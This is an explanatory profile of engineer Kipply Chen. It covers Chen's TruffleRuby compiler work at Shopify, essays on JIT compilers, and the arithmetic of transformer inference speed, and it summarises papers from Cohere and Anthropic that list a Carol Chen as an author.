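# The career of Kipply Chen: from compilers to Cohere and Anthropic

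## Who Kipply Chen is, and the compiler work at Shopify

Kipply Chen is an engineer who worked on compilers for the programming language Ruby at Shopify, then on large language models at Cohere and later at Anthropic. Shopify is a Canadian company that sells software for running online shops. Cohere trains language models and sells them to businesses, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. People in machine learning mostly know Chen for the 2022 essay "Transformer Inference Arithmetic", on how fast a language model can run. EleutherAI's *transformer math*, a guide to the arithmetic of training, recommends Chen's writing on what it costs to run a trained model.

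A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most use a design called the transformer. During training, developers adjust the network's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. Chen's work at Shopify, which began with advertising software and ended with a compiler, did not involve language models.

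Chen publishes under several names. They blog at kipp.ly, and their GitHub profile, kipply, links to the blog and to the handle @kipperrii. On GitHub, Chen has pinned two compiler projects, TruffleRuby and Graal. Shopify used the more formal name Carol Chen in the byline of an engineering post, and Chen asks to be cited as "Chen, Carol" in the 2022 essay. A research paper that lists a Carol Chen as an author may therefore be theirs, but the name is common, so the employer or subject must also match.

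### The internships

Chen, writing as kipply, says in *real good things about internships* that they first interned at Shopify in the summer of 2018 and returned three times. The company let them split the early work into two internships of two months each to fit their summer holidays. They spent those four months on a team building an application that let merchants advertise on Facebook and sell products through Instagram. Chen wrote code that used Facebook's API and worked directly with Facebook's engineers to get technical support and agree on goals.

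For the third internship, Chen moved to a neighbouring team and worked 20 hours a week for four months. The term included Black Friday and Cyber Monday, a huge week for Shopify, and a part-timer could not easily join in the daily work. Chen instead took on a separate project, extending an open-source application to generate the starting code for "Marketing Activity extensions" in either Rails or Node.js, two common web frameworks. They led the project, which they described as not huge, and kept the other teams informed of its progress.

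Chen mentions one other employer from these years, Hatch Canada, where they worked part-time on projects they chose themselves. They could also have joined a cohort at Y Combinator, the startup accelerator, but chose an internship at Shopify instead.

Chen did the compiler work during their last internship at Shopify, and was not an employee of Oracle, where TruffleRuby originated. They have said they spent four months working on or with TruffleRuby, a fast implementation of Ruby, and the dates fit a term that began in January 2020. Shopify's internships start in January, May or September and last four to eight months. Chen published a post about TruffleRuby at the end of March 2020, and wrote their account of the internships in their last week, when the company was already working remotely because of COVID-19.

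Chen had not gone to college, and in an essay on that choice recalls being "burned" on TruffleRuby by never having taken a course in operating systems or concurrency. Shopify gave Chen some room to catch up. It paid for textbooks and let them take a day to read up on a subject, or to attend a workshop on virtual machines without asking anyone first. At the end of the term, Chen turned down an offer to stay and left for a full-time job at an employer they did not name.

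### How a just-in-time compiler works

A Ruby program might have a loop that calls a method `add(a, b)`, which returns `a + b`, a million times. An interpreter, a program that reads code and carries it out directly, has to find out what `a` and `b` are on every call, because Ruby uses the same plus sign to add numbers and to join pieces of text.

A compiler translates code into machine code, the instructions that the chip executes. An ordinary compiler does this before the program starts, which works well for a language like C because the programmer declares which values are integers. Ruby code has no such declarations, so a compiler working in advance would have to handle every kind of value that might appear.

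A just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates a program into machine code while the program runs. It can let the interpreter handle the first few thousand calls to a function and record the types of the values involved. If `a` and `b` have always been integers, it produces machine code that only adds integers, preceded by a quick check that both values are still integers.

Then a call passes in two pieces of text. The check fails, so the program leaves the machine code and the interpreter takes over from that point, joining the text correctly. This is called deoptimization. It takes time, but the answer is still right, so the compiler can optimize for the usual case and leave the rare ones out of the machine code.

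TruffleRuby relies on such bets more than other Ruby implementations do. Chris Seaton started it in early 2013 as an internship project at Oracle Labs. According to Seaton's *TruffleRuby*, the code became open source in 2014, spent three years as part of JRuby, another Ruby implementation, and became a separate project in 2017. Shopify has sponsored its development since 2019.

With this design, developers write a Ruby interpreter instead of writing a compiler by hand. They use a framework called Truffle, in which an object called a node represents each part of the Ruby program. GraalVM, Oracle's modified version of the Java virtual machine, then turns the interpreter into machine code by partial evaluation. It takes the interpreter and the program being run, computes in advance everything that depends only on the program, and compiles the rest. Developers can therefore improve the machine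 code for a piece of Ruby by changing how one node behaves in the interpreter.

### The "||=" optimization

Chen's change concerned the Ruby operator `||=`. The line `@price ||= load_price` assigns a value to `@price` only if the variable does not have one yet. Programmers mostly use the operator for lazy initialization, which delays slow work until something needs the result. The first call runs `load_price`, and every later call uses the stored value. Ruby defines the operator as "assign if", but programmers tend to mean "assign once", so a compiler that relies only on the definition produces machine code for a right-hand side that will probably never run again.

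In Shopify's post *Optimizing Ruby Lazy Initialization in TruffleRuby with Deoptimization*, the engineer who made the change describes it in the first person. Shopify's index of engineering posts lists the author as Carol Chen and the date as 31 March 2020, and TruffleRuby's developers credited the change to the GitHub account kipply. Chen recalls writing a post for Shopify's engineering blog about the first code change they shipped that term, and says the post reached the top of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and stayed on the front page for more than twelve hours.

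Before changing anything, Chen checked whether the "assign once" habit was common enough to be worth the trouble. They wrote a script that parses Ruby files and looks for the operator, and ran it on 20 popular open-source projects, among them the package manager Homebrew, the job processor Sidekiq and several of Shopify's own. The script counted a use as lazy initialization in two situations:

- The value on the right is a constant, such as a number, a piece of text or an empty list.
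- The line stands in a method that takes no arguments, it assigns to a variable belonging to an object or class, and the name of the variable contains the name of the method or the other way round. A method `get_a` that sets `@a` would qualify.

It found 2,082 uses of `||=` and classed 64% of them as lazy initialization. In the comments to the script, which Shopify put online the day before the post, Chen calls the numbers "fuzzy" because no one can tell for certain from code alone what its author meant. Chen expected the rules to miss many real cases and include few false ones, so the true share is probably higher. They also considered profiling running programs, which might have been a better measure but would have left fewer usable projects.

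The survey is good evidence of how people write Ruby but weaker evidence of how often the optimization applies, because the script never ran the code. A local variable that starts out empty on every call can pass the first rule, even though the right-hand side of its assignment runs every time. The same problem arises when thousands of objects of a class each set their own `@price` once, because TruffleRuby counts how often the line runs its right-hand side across all of them.

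Before Chen's change, TruffleRuby represented `||=` with a general node called `OrNode`, which recorded how often the program took each of its two branches. This profile didn't help with lazy initialization, where the first call takes the right branch and later calls take the left. By the time the compiler uses the profile, both branches have run, so it compiles both.

Chen wrote a replacement called `OrLazyValueDefinedNode`, which differs only in how it treats the right-hand side. It counts how many times that side has run. While the count is below two, the compiler leaves the right-hand side out and puts a deoptimization in its place. If the program needs the right-hand side again, TruffleRuby discards the machine code and returns to the interpreter, which does the assignment. Once the count reaches two, the compiler treats the line as it did before the change, so code that uses `||=` for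 some other purpose is deoptimized only once. Apart from adding the new node, Chen had to change only one line of TruffleRuby, in the part that translates Ruby's syntax into nodes.

On a short sample method, the new version compiled about 6% faster, and its machine code took up about 63% less memory, with roughly half as many instructions. The reduction is so large because the compiler expands a single call on the right-hand side into a lot of control flow and memory access, all of which the change removes. Chen compared simplified graphs of the method with and without the change, and noted that they could inspect the real graphs that Graal produces at each stage of compilation.

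Chen wrote that in a large project the effect would be lost in the noise. Smaller machine code takes up less memory and cache and should make a program faster, "though it's difficult to prove", and Chen gave no figure for running speed. The 6% and 63% come from a sample chosen to show the pattern, so they are weak evidence about a whole application. The post also reports that TruffleRuby ran nine times faster than the standard implementation, but that result is for the project as a whole on one benchmark, an emulator of an old Nintendo console. At the time, Shopify was testing TruffleRuby on mirrored traffic from its storefronts.

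The change reached users on 19 May 2020. GraalVM (2020) listed it among the main Ruby changes in version 20.1.0 and linked to a blog post about it. In the fuller release notes for GraalVM's *TruffleRuby*, the developers also credit kipply with four smaller changes. Three filled gaps in the interface that C extensions use to communicate with Ruby, and kipply shared credit for one of these with a second contributor. The fourth made the default random-number generator use a different seed each time Ruby starts. The release contained more than a hundred such fixes and compatibility improvements for Ruby, so Chen's share of the work was small, as one would expect from an internship of a few months.

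### The essays on JIT compilers

Chen also wrote two essays on their blog that explain JIT compilers to programmers who have never worked on one. The publication dates are unclear. The first essay is an introduction that refers readers to the second, *How JIT Compilers are Implemented and Fast: Julia, Pypy, LuaJIT, Graal and More*.

In the introduction, kipply teaches with toy programs a few lines long. The toy interpreter prints if its input matches the text of a print statement. The toy compiler turns its input into machine code and writes that to a file, with a comment that someone else will execute it later. The toy JIT compiler goes through a list of functions, translating each one and running it immediately. Elsewhere, kipply uses a two-line program whose first line tells the computer to sleep for a long time and whose second line is nonsense. Python and Ruby can report the nonsense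 without sleeping first because they translate a program into an intermediate form called bytecode before running it.

Chen's main argument is that most JIT compilers are badly named. They start with Julia, a language for numerical work, because its compiler does fit the name. When Chen defines a function `multiply(x, y)` and calls it on 1 and 2, Julia compiles a version for integers, which it reuses for 2 and 3. Calling the function on 1.4 and 4 makes Julia compile another version. Chen then prints the low-level code for both. The integer version is a single multiplication, while the mixed version first converts the integer to a decimal number. Julia compiles each version right before the program needs it, and Chen remarks that "a lazy version of an ordinary compiler" might be a better description.

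PyPy (a fast implementation of Python), Java and the JavaScript engines in web browsers instead aim, in Chen's words, at "compiling optimal code at an optimal time", and they leave some code uncompiled. Compiling a function that runs only twice takes more time than it saves. Waiting also lets the interpreter observe things that the source doesn't show, such as the range of an integer or the keys in a table. A compiler that starts early has less of this information and produces slower code, but waiting keeps the program in the slow interpreter for longer. Chen calls the trade-off between a quick start and a high top speed zero-sum, "or at least small-sum".

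Chen uses the same reasoning to correct a claim from earlier in the essay, that JIT compilation could only make C slower. The claim holds for a JIT compiler that works like Julia's, which would produce much the same machine code as an ordinary C compiler and add compile time. A JIT compiler that first collected data on the program as it ran could in principle produce better code and make up for the time spent compiling. Chen thinks this isn't feasible, and points to a compromise called profile-guided optimization, in which a developer compiles a program, runs it to collect data, and compiles it again using that data.

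The essay also describes the drawbacks of JIT compilation. A JIT-compiled program needs time to warm up and uses more memory. On a web server, the first visitors may get painfully slow responses, and a program can slow down again halfway through if the compiler translates many functions at once. Someone comparing two languages has to check whether the benchmark allowed for warm-up and whether the warm-up took unreasonably long.

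Chen's change to TruffleRuby is a small example of the argument, since the right-hand side of a typical `||=` is best left uncompiled. The second essay covers deoptimization; inlining, in which a compiler copies the body of a function into the place that calls it; and tiering, in which a system recompiles frequently run code with more effort. It also covers tracing compilers such as LuaJIT, which record the path a program takes through a frequently run loop and compile that path, and PyPy's variant, which traces the interpreter while it runs the program.

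## Cohere and the essay on how fast language models can run

Chen was working at Cohere by August 2021. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink et al., 2021) lists Carol Chen as the fifth of seven authors, with Cohere in Toronto as the affiliation. The name alone is weak evidence that this is Kipply Chen, but Chen later thanked one of the other authors, Adrien Morisot, in "Transformer Inference Arithmetic".

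There appears to be no public record of when or how Chen joined Cohere, or of Chen's job title there. The unnamed employer Chen joined after Shopify may have been Cohere.

Cohere published little about its research in these years. Morisot, writing as amorisot, mentions contributing to a couple of papers there "before we largely stopped publishing to focus on creating the product". One report that did come out, *Scalable Training of Language Models using JAX pjit and TPUv4* (Yoo, Perlin and colleagues, 2022), explains how FAX, Cohere's software for training models, uses a JIT compiler to divide a training step among many chips. Chen is not one of its four authors or one of the people they thank, though a compiler engineer could well have worked on this. The filtration paper is therefore the only one of the two that documents Chen's work at Cohere, and it does not list each author's contributions.

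### Filtering harmful text out of the training data

A language model trained on web pages also learns from racist ones. Developers often remove these with a blocklist, which discards any page containing a forbidden word. A blocklist misses hateful pages that avoid the listed words, and it discards harmless pages that use them, such as a history of racism. Ngo and colleagues used a language model to build a filter that took account of what a page was about.

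The method has five steps:

1. Train a model on the unfiltered text. Cohere's had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and learned from 366 GB of web text.
2. Write "trigger phrases", short statements of the views to remove. One was "Antifa is anti-American."
3. Take the beginning of each document and add a trigger phrase to the end, keeping the whole within 384 tokens.
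4. Have the model calculate how likely the phrase is, given the text before it. The score is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never above zero, and a score closer to zero means a more likely phrase.
5. Remove every document whose highest score for any phrase is above a chosen threshold, then train a new model on what remains.

The idea is that a racist slogan is unlikely to follow a recipe but fairly likely to follow a racist rant. Cohere ran a blocklist first and set the threshold at −4.0, which shrank the dataset by 3.7%.

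Eleven people at Cohere read samples of the documents to check the ranking. They classed 9.43% of those marked for removal as harmful, about 14 times the 0.66% rate among those marked to keep. Another 5.86% of the documents marked for removal discussed a sensitive topic without endorsing harmful views, or argued against such views, and 83% were harmless. The pages that scored above the threshold for the Antifa phrase included a newspaper's rules for reader comments.

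The filter also missed many harmful documents. Ngo and colleagues describe the high-scoring documents as the top 10%. If the samples represent that tenth and the other nine tenths of the corpus, nearly 40% of the harmful documents were in the part the filter would keep, because that part is so much larger.

The team trained 355-million-parameter models on different versions of the data to test whether filtering changed their behaviour. Each model produced 5,000 texts in response to prompts, and Perspective, an automated service for rating comments, scored them for toxicity. The team also ran two standard tests. LAMBADA measures how often a model correctly predicts the last word of a passage, and the One Billion Word Benchmark measures perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

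| Training data | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity | Maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 67.99% | 41.26 | 0.93 |
| Blocklist only | 62.19% | 46.68 | 0.88 |
| Blocklist and trigger phrases | 67.54% | 43.49 | 0.78 |
| Blocklist only, then 30,000 more steps on the data filtered both ways | 61.89% | 47.65 | 0.80 |

Filtering with trigger phrases lowered toxicity but slightly worsened results on the other tests. The last row shows that further training an existing model on cleaner data brought most of the same reduction in toxicity, though the model did not regain the accuracy it had lost to the blocklist. This approach is useful to a developer who cannot afford to train a new model.

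The toxicity scores call for some caution because Ngo and colleagues themselves criticise Perspective for demographic bias and a fixed definition of toxicity. It is also odd that a model did so much better on LAMBADA after the team removed still more data from the blocklisted set. They take this as a sign of a better training corpus, but they report only one score per setup, so the effect of chance is unknown.

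They suggest that hateful text in the tests themselves partly explains the lost performance. About 2.3% of the examples in the One Billion Word Benchmark include a word from the blocklist. The follow-up experiment doesn't support this explanation very well. When the team removed such examples from the tests, smaller models trained on filtered data still did worse than models trained on unfiltered data.

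Ngo and colleagues list several other limits. The method requires first training a fairly large model on the unfiltered text, because models of 128 million and 355 million parameters did not rank documents reliably. Phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia, perhaps because the corpus contained so much news. The filter reads only the start of a page and may miss harmful text about events more recent than its training data. Automatically generated trigger phrases were gibberish and found nothing. Ngo and colleagues also warn that a government or company could use the same method to remove its opponents' speech from a dataset.

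### Where the essay came from

"Transformer Inference Arithmetic" is about a different problem, how long a finished model takes to answer. It ends with a short dialogue in which someone suggests that Chen better understand "our big model inferencing latency", the delay before a result arrives. Chen mentions working at a language modelling company but does not name it, and avoids using its private benchmarks.

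The company was probably Cohere. Chen was there in August 2021, the essay dates from 2022, and it thanks Morisot, who, writing as amorisot, says they worked on machine learning at Cohere and started its search team. Chen gives the most thanks to James Bradbury, one of the creators of JAX, the Google software on which Cohere built FAX. Yoo and colleagues also thank Bradbury. Chen also thanks Reiner Pope, who has since lectured on the same subject. This evidence is circumstantial, and none of these people says that Chen wrote the essay as part of a job at Cohere.

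The essay's main example is a model from Anthropic, though Chen did not work there yet. Anthropic had published the model's dimensions in December 2021, so anyone could use them. Chen's later survey of language models, *transformer taxonomy*, lists it with 52 billion parameters, 64 layers and an embedding dimension of 8,192, which means the model represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers.

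### Counting the parameters

Estimating how long a model takes to run first requires knowing how many parameters the chip has to read. Chen explains how to count them in a companion post, *transformer param count*.

A transformer consists of a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The first, self-attention, lets a token draw on information from other tokens. It uses four square grids of numbers, or matrices, with d × d parameters each, where d is the embedding dimension. The second part is a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. It has two matrices of 4 × d × d parameters. That makes 4 + 8 = 12 times d² for a layer, and so

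parameters ≈ 12 × layers × d².

For Anthropic's model this comes to 12 × 64 × 8,192², or 51,539,607,552 parameters. In the post, kipply writes that rounding this up to 52 billion is "probably cheating" and looks for the remaining half a billion. The model also has a table that turns each of the 65,536 tokens in its vocabulary into a list of 8,192 numbers, which adds 536,870,912 parameters. A second table of the same size turns the final result back into tokens, bringing the total to about 52.5 billion. The rest of the network is small enough to ignore.

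The formula relies on two design conventions, the factor of four in the feed-forward network and the square shape of the attention matrices. Chen checked the second convention against published tables for OpenAI's GPT models and Google DeepMind's Gopher. It held for all but one GPT-3 model, whose dimension is off by 20, and Chen wondered whether that was a typo.

### Why 208 tokens take as long as one

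Each parameter usually takes up two bytes, so 52 billion parameters take up 104 GB. The chip stores them in its main memory and has to move them to its arithmetic units every time it runs the model. The essay uses Nvidia's A100, which can read about 1.5 × 10¹² bytes a second and do 312 × 10¹² arithmetic operations a second.

Reading all the parameters once takes

104 × 10⁹ ÷ 1.5 × 10¹² ≈ 0.069 seconds, or 69 milliseconds.

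The arithmetic for a single token takes far less time. The model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 104 × 10⁹ operations. At 312 × 10¹² operations a second, the chip finishes them in about a third of a millisecond and spends the rest of the 69 milliseconds waiting for data. Such a computation is called memory-bound because the speed of memory limits it, and a chip with faster arithmetic would not speed it up.

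The chip can use the waiting time to process more tokens, since it needs to read each parameter only once for all of them. Two tokens need twice the arithmetic and the same reading. The arithmetic catches up with the reading at

312 × 10¹² ÷ 1.5 × 10¹² = 208 tokens.

A pass through the model takes about 69 milliseconds for any number of tokens up to 208. Beyond that, the pass is compute-bound, meaning its speed is limited by arithmetic, and 416 tokens take twice as long as 208. The threshold doesn't depend on the model's size, because doubling the number of parameters doubles both the reading and the arithmetic.

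This explains why a language model can process a question much faster than it can generate an answer. All the question's tokens are available at the start, so the chip can process them together. The answer's tokens have to be generated one at a time, because each depends on the one before, and each requires the chip to read all the parameters again. A company with many users can still fill the chip's idle time by running their requests together, which engineers call batching. Ten users waiting for their next token can share one 69-millisecond pass.

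The example model does not fit on one A100 with 40 GB of memory, the version Yoo and colleagues mention. Three would hold the parameters, but Chen's calculation uses four. With tensor parallelism, which Cohere also used for training, each chip holds a quarter of every large matrix. The four chips read their shares at the same time, so the pass takes about 17 milliseconds instead of 69. The 17 milliseconds do not include the time the chips spend exchanging results after most layers.

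### The KV cache

The calculation so far leaves out how the model uses earlier text. In self-attention, each token produces a query, a key and a value, which are three lists of numbers. The model compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens to determine how relevant each token is, then combines their values, weighted by relevance.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so a program can store them in a KV cache and compute only those of the newest token. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for each new token.

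The cache takes up memory. Anthropic's model has to store a key and a value in each of 64 layers, each with 8,192 numbers of two bytes:

2 × 64 × 8,192 × 2 = 2,097,152 bytes, or about 2 MB per token.

A request of 2,048 tokens needs more than 4 GB. Three A100s together have 120 GB, and the parameters take 104 GB. The remaining 16 GB is only about enough for four such requests.

For batches this small, Chen advises dropping the cache and accepting the extra arithmetic, since the chips are memory-bound and have spare computing capacity. By the essay's own threshold, this is a mistake. Without a cache, the model would have to process all 8,192 tokens of four 2,048-token requests at every step, 39 times the 208 tokens that fit into the waiting time. On four chips, a step would take around 680 milliseconds. With the cache, the chips read the parameters in 17 milliseconds and the stored keys and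 values in another 3.

Recomputing the keys and values requires running almost the entire model, because the keys in one layer depend on the output of the layer before. The matrices that produce the keys and values hold only a sixth of the parameters, but even a sixth of the work would be well above the threshold.

The advice does no harm if the requests together contain fewer than about 208 tokens, as when four users have each typed a sentence or two. But it also helps little, because a cache for 200 tokens takes only 0.4 GB and the chips read it in a fraction of a millisecond. Chen seems to have mistakenly judged by the small number of requests, when the number of tokens in them is what matters.

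### Predicted and measured speeds

Chen compared the method's predictions with measured times for a 13-billion-parameter model. Reading the parameters on one A100 should take 16.8 milliseconds per token, but the measured time was 22.0 milliseconds. On two chips, the predicted time was 8.4 milliseconds and the measured time was 13.5.

The formula uses only the size of the model and the speed of the memory, and it accounts for about three quarters of the time on one chip, which is good for such a simple formula. It is less accurate for two chips. It predicts that a second chip will double the speed, but the speed rose by a factor of 1.6.

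Chen tries to explain the gap by work that the formula leaves out. A chip also has to write each layer's intermediate results to memory and read them back, and two chips have to communicate. The gap is almost the same in both tests, 5.2 milliseconds on one chip and 5.1 on two. Communication cannot explain the gap on one chip, and if it took any noticeable time on two, at least some of the other overhead must have shrunk. Two measurements are too few to separate the causes.

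The predictions are therefore best read as lower limits. An engineer can use them to see that a 52-billion-parameter model will never produce a token in 5 milliseconds on four A100s, or that a program taking 100 milliseconds has room for improvement. They are less useful for choosing between two setups that differ by a few milliseconds. *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, another analysis of the same question, also uses 1.5 × 10¹² bytes a second for the A100 but allows for overhead from the start by assuming that chips work at around 40% of their capacity.

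Engineers need a more detailed model to make decisions about cost. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) accounts for the limits on arithmetic, memory and the network between chips, including network delays. Erdil then searches over batch sizes and ways of dividing the model across chips to find the fastest generation at a given cost per token. A larger batch lets more users share each read of the parameters, but each user may wait longer for the next token.

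### Newer chips

The essay uses hardware figures from 2022, and its threshold of 208 is for the A100. In *How fast can an LLM go?*, Finn does the same calculation for a newer chip that performs 3.96 × 10¹⁵ operations and reads 6.70 × 10¹² bytes a second, and gets 295 tokens. The ratio of the two figures is about 591, but the threshold is half that because Finn stores each parameter in one byte instead of two. This halves the time to read a parameter, while the arithmetic still takes two operations.

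In a 2026 lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Pope analysed a rack of 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in much the same way, starting from the time needed to process the parameters and the time needed for the KV cache. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of notes on Pope's lecture, lists Rubin-generation chips as having 288 GB of memory each, readable at 20 × 10¹² bytes a second. Anthropic's old model would fit on one of these chips, and reading its parameters would take about 5 milliseconds instead of 69.

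Pope also uses these two figures to derive a natural time per token for a server. A chip that reads its whole memory once for each token takes about 15 milliseconds per token (288 GB ÷ 20 TB/s), and Pope puts the time at around 20 milliseconds for many generations of memory. The same calculation for a 40 GB A100 gives 27 milliseconds. Memory has become larger and faster, so developers have been able to run much bigger models at a similar number of tokens per second.

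## The move to Anthropic and the later use of the essays

Chen was probably working at Anthropic by September 2022. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022), published that month, lists a Carol Chen among its 16 authors from Anthropic and Harvard. If Chen wrote "Transformer Inference Arithmetic" at Cohere earlier that year, Chen moved in the first nine months of 2022. Neither Chen nor Anthropic appears to have given a start date, a job title or a reason for the move.

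*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives the most specific account of Chen's work at Anthropic. Its contribution statement lists Sheer El Showk, Carol Chen and Jennifer Zhou as having "worked on data" for pretraining, a model's first training on a large body of text. This is probably the same Carol Chen who co-wrote a paper on filtering such text at Cohere, since both the name and the subject match, but the author lists give only a name.

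The same statement credits Tom Brown, Tom Conerly and Zac Hatfield-Dodds with efficient sampling, or generating text quickly from a trained model. Chen's essay is about this subject, but the statement does not mention Chen in connection with that work.

Carol Chen is also listed on two Anthropic papers from June and July 2023. Chen's position in the author lists is weak evidence of how much they contributed, because three of the four papers list most authors alphabetically. It is unclear whether Chen still works at Anthropic in 2026.

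### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is a method for training a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label them. Developers had mostly relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the preference model scores highly. This usually takes tens of thousands of human judgements. Bai and colleagues replaced the judgements about harm with around ten written principles, which they called a constitution, and kept the human judgements about helpfulness.

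The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful, which complied with most harmful requests. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then had the model criticise its answer and rewrite it, and the new version advised against hacking. They repeated this several times, picking a principle at random for each round, and trained a model on the final answers.

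In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and the human judgements about helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning as before.

Crowdworkers compared models of 52 billion parameters, the same size as the example in Chen's essay. They rated the models trained with a constitution as less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human judgements about harm. The constitution-trained models almost never gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", and usually explained their objection instead.

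The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage. The crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The older type of model was trained on human judgements made without that instruction, and Bai and colleagues think those judgements rewarded evasion. Part of the difference may therefore come from the new instructions. In a separate test that scored each answer on its own, both types of model became less harmful during training.

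Jared Kaplan developed the main ideas in discussion with Yuntao Bai, who ran most of the experiments. Chen is credited for the data behind the underlying models, which the team would have needed whatever method they used afterwards.

### Three papers on understanding models

The other papers that list Chen are about what happens inside a neural network, whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted, and whose opinions a model's answers resemble.

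Elhage and colleagues investigated why a single neuron, one of the small units that make up a neural network, often responds to several unrelated things. They trained tiny networks to represent five features, or properties of the input, with only two numbers. Each feature can be drawn as an arrow on a flat sheet of paper:

- When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest.
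- When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of arrows pointing in opposite directions.
- When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Features that share space interfere with each other, but rare features seldom appear together, so the network loses little by storing them together. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. If large models do the same, researchers cannot understand them by examining one neuron at a time. Elhage and colleagues show that superposition happens in small networks, but they say it is very unclear how far the results apply to real ones. They mark six people as core research contributors, and Chen is not among them.

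The second paper is about chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. This reasoning often improves the answer but may not reflect how the model reached it. Earlier studies had found that a hint in the question could sway a model without appearing in its reasoning, and that a model often gave the same answer after researchers cut its reasoning short or inserted mistakes. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tried to make the reasoning more reliable by splitting each question into smaller ones.

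One of their questions was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. A model can split this into a question about each band. In factored decomposition, the model answers each smaller question separately, without seeing the original, so a hint in the original is less likely to affect those answers. The model then uses all the smaller questions and their answers to answer the original question. In a simpler version, the model writes the smaller questions and their answers in one go, with the original question in view.

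The researchers tested both versions on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using a model with the same base as Claude 1.3. In the two sensitivity columns below, a higher score means the answer depended more on the written reasoning. The last column shows how accuracy changed when the input contained a biasing hint, such as an answer suggested by the user.

| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity to shortened reasoning | Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | Change with biasing hints |
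|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6 | −11.3 points |
| Decomposition in one go | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7 | −16.0 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6 | −3.6 points |

Factored decomposition did best on all three measures of faithfulness, but its accuracy was about four points lower. The evidence for the simpler version is less convincing, because that version did worse than chain of thought when there were hints. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rank it higher overall only because they give the three measures equal weight. They also tested only one model, and no one can observe a model's true reasoning directly to check the scores.

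Ansh Radhakrishnan and Karina Nguyen did all the experiments. The contribution statement includes Chen only among the remaining authors, who helped with models, infrastructure or other support.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen et al., 2023) lists Chen as one of 18 authors. The researchers gave an Anthropic model 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys of public opinion. For each question, they compared the probability the model assigned to each option with the share of people in a country who chose it. They scored similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so identical sets score 1. They then averaged each country's scores over all the questions.

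The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they could still differ widely from American opinion. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond worked better, but could produce stereotypes. When the researchers asked for a Russian view of sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%. About 31% of Russians chose that option, and 42.1% said such sex was acceptable.

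Durmus and colleagues think the model leans towards Western opinions because most of its pretraining text was in English and most of the human feedback came from North Americans. They did not test this by changing the data. The scores are also based on each country's average, which hides disagreement within the country. The surveys were designed for people rather than language models.

### How others use the inference arithmetic

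Chen's survey of language models, "Transformer Taxonomy", gives the figures needed to apply the formulas in Chen's other posts to a particular model.

The guide in which EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models, recommends Chen's essay gives this basic formula for the arithmetic in a training run:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. For inference the factor is two instead of six, so training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as processing it later. For a model of 52 billion parameters, that is 312 billion operations against 104 billion.

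Companies use the same kind of calculation to decide how many chips to buy or rent. In *Inference Arithmetic*, a talk for the company Doubleword, Finn applies it to a service that processes large numbers of requests cheaply for customers who can wait for the results. Doubleword needs to know how many requests a chip can handle, and finding out by experiment is slow and expensive. The talk's title resembles that of Chen's essay, but this is weak evidence that Finn took the method from it.

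The article on how fast a language model can go, which Finn last revised in July 2026, applies the method to a whole service with many users. Its main example is a model of about 69 billion parameters on two Nvidia H100 chips. Finn's calculation uses the chips' combined speeds of 3.96 × 10¹⁵ operations and 6.70 × 10¹² bytes per second.

Suppose that 64 people use the model at once, and each sends a prompt of 1,024 tokens and receives an answer of the same length. Processing one prompt is compute-bound and takes about 37 milliseconds. Generating the next token for all 64 users is memory-bound. The chips have to read 69.3 GB of parameters and 16.1 GB of stored keys and values, which takes

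85.5 × 10⁹ ÷ 6.70 × 10¹² ≈ 0.0128 seconds, or 12.8 milliseconds.

A complete answer therefore takes about 13 seconds, and the two chips together produce around 5,000 tokens a second.

The KV cache in this example is much smaller than it would be for the model in Chen's essay. Finn's model stores 1,024 numbers for each key or value in a layer, compared with 8,192 in Anthropic's old model, and uses one byte per number instead of two. Each token takes up about 0.16 MB instead of 2 MB. At the old size, the cache for the same 64 users would need 206 GB, more than the parameters of either model take up. The smaller cache allows far larger batches than the four long requests in Chen's example.

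Finn also describes how to use the arithmetic units when they would otherwise be idle during memory reads. The two chips can process up to 295 tokens before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and generating one token for each of 64 users uses only 64 of those. A program can fill the other 231 with pieces of new users' prompts, a technique called chunked prefill. In this example, the idle time is enough to process all the prompts. In practice the technique adds a little time, because the chips have to reread the stored keys and values of earlier pieces for each new piece.

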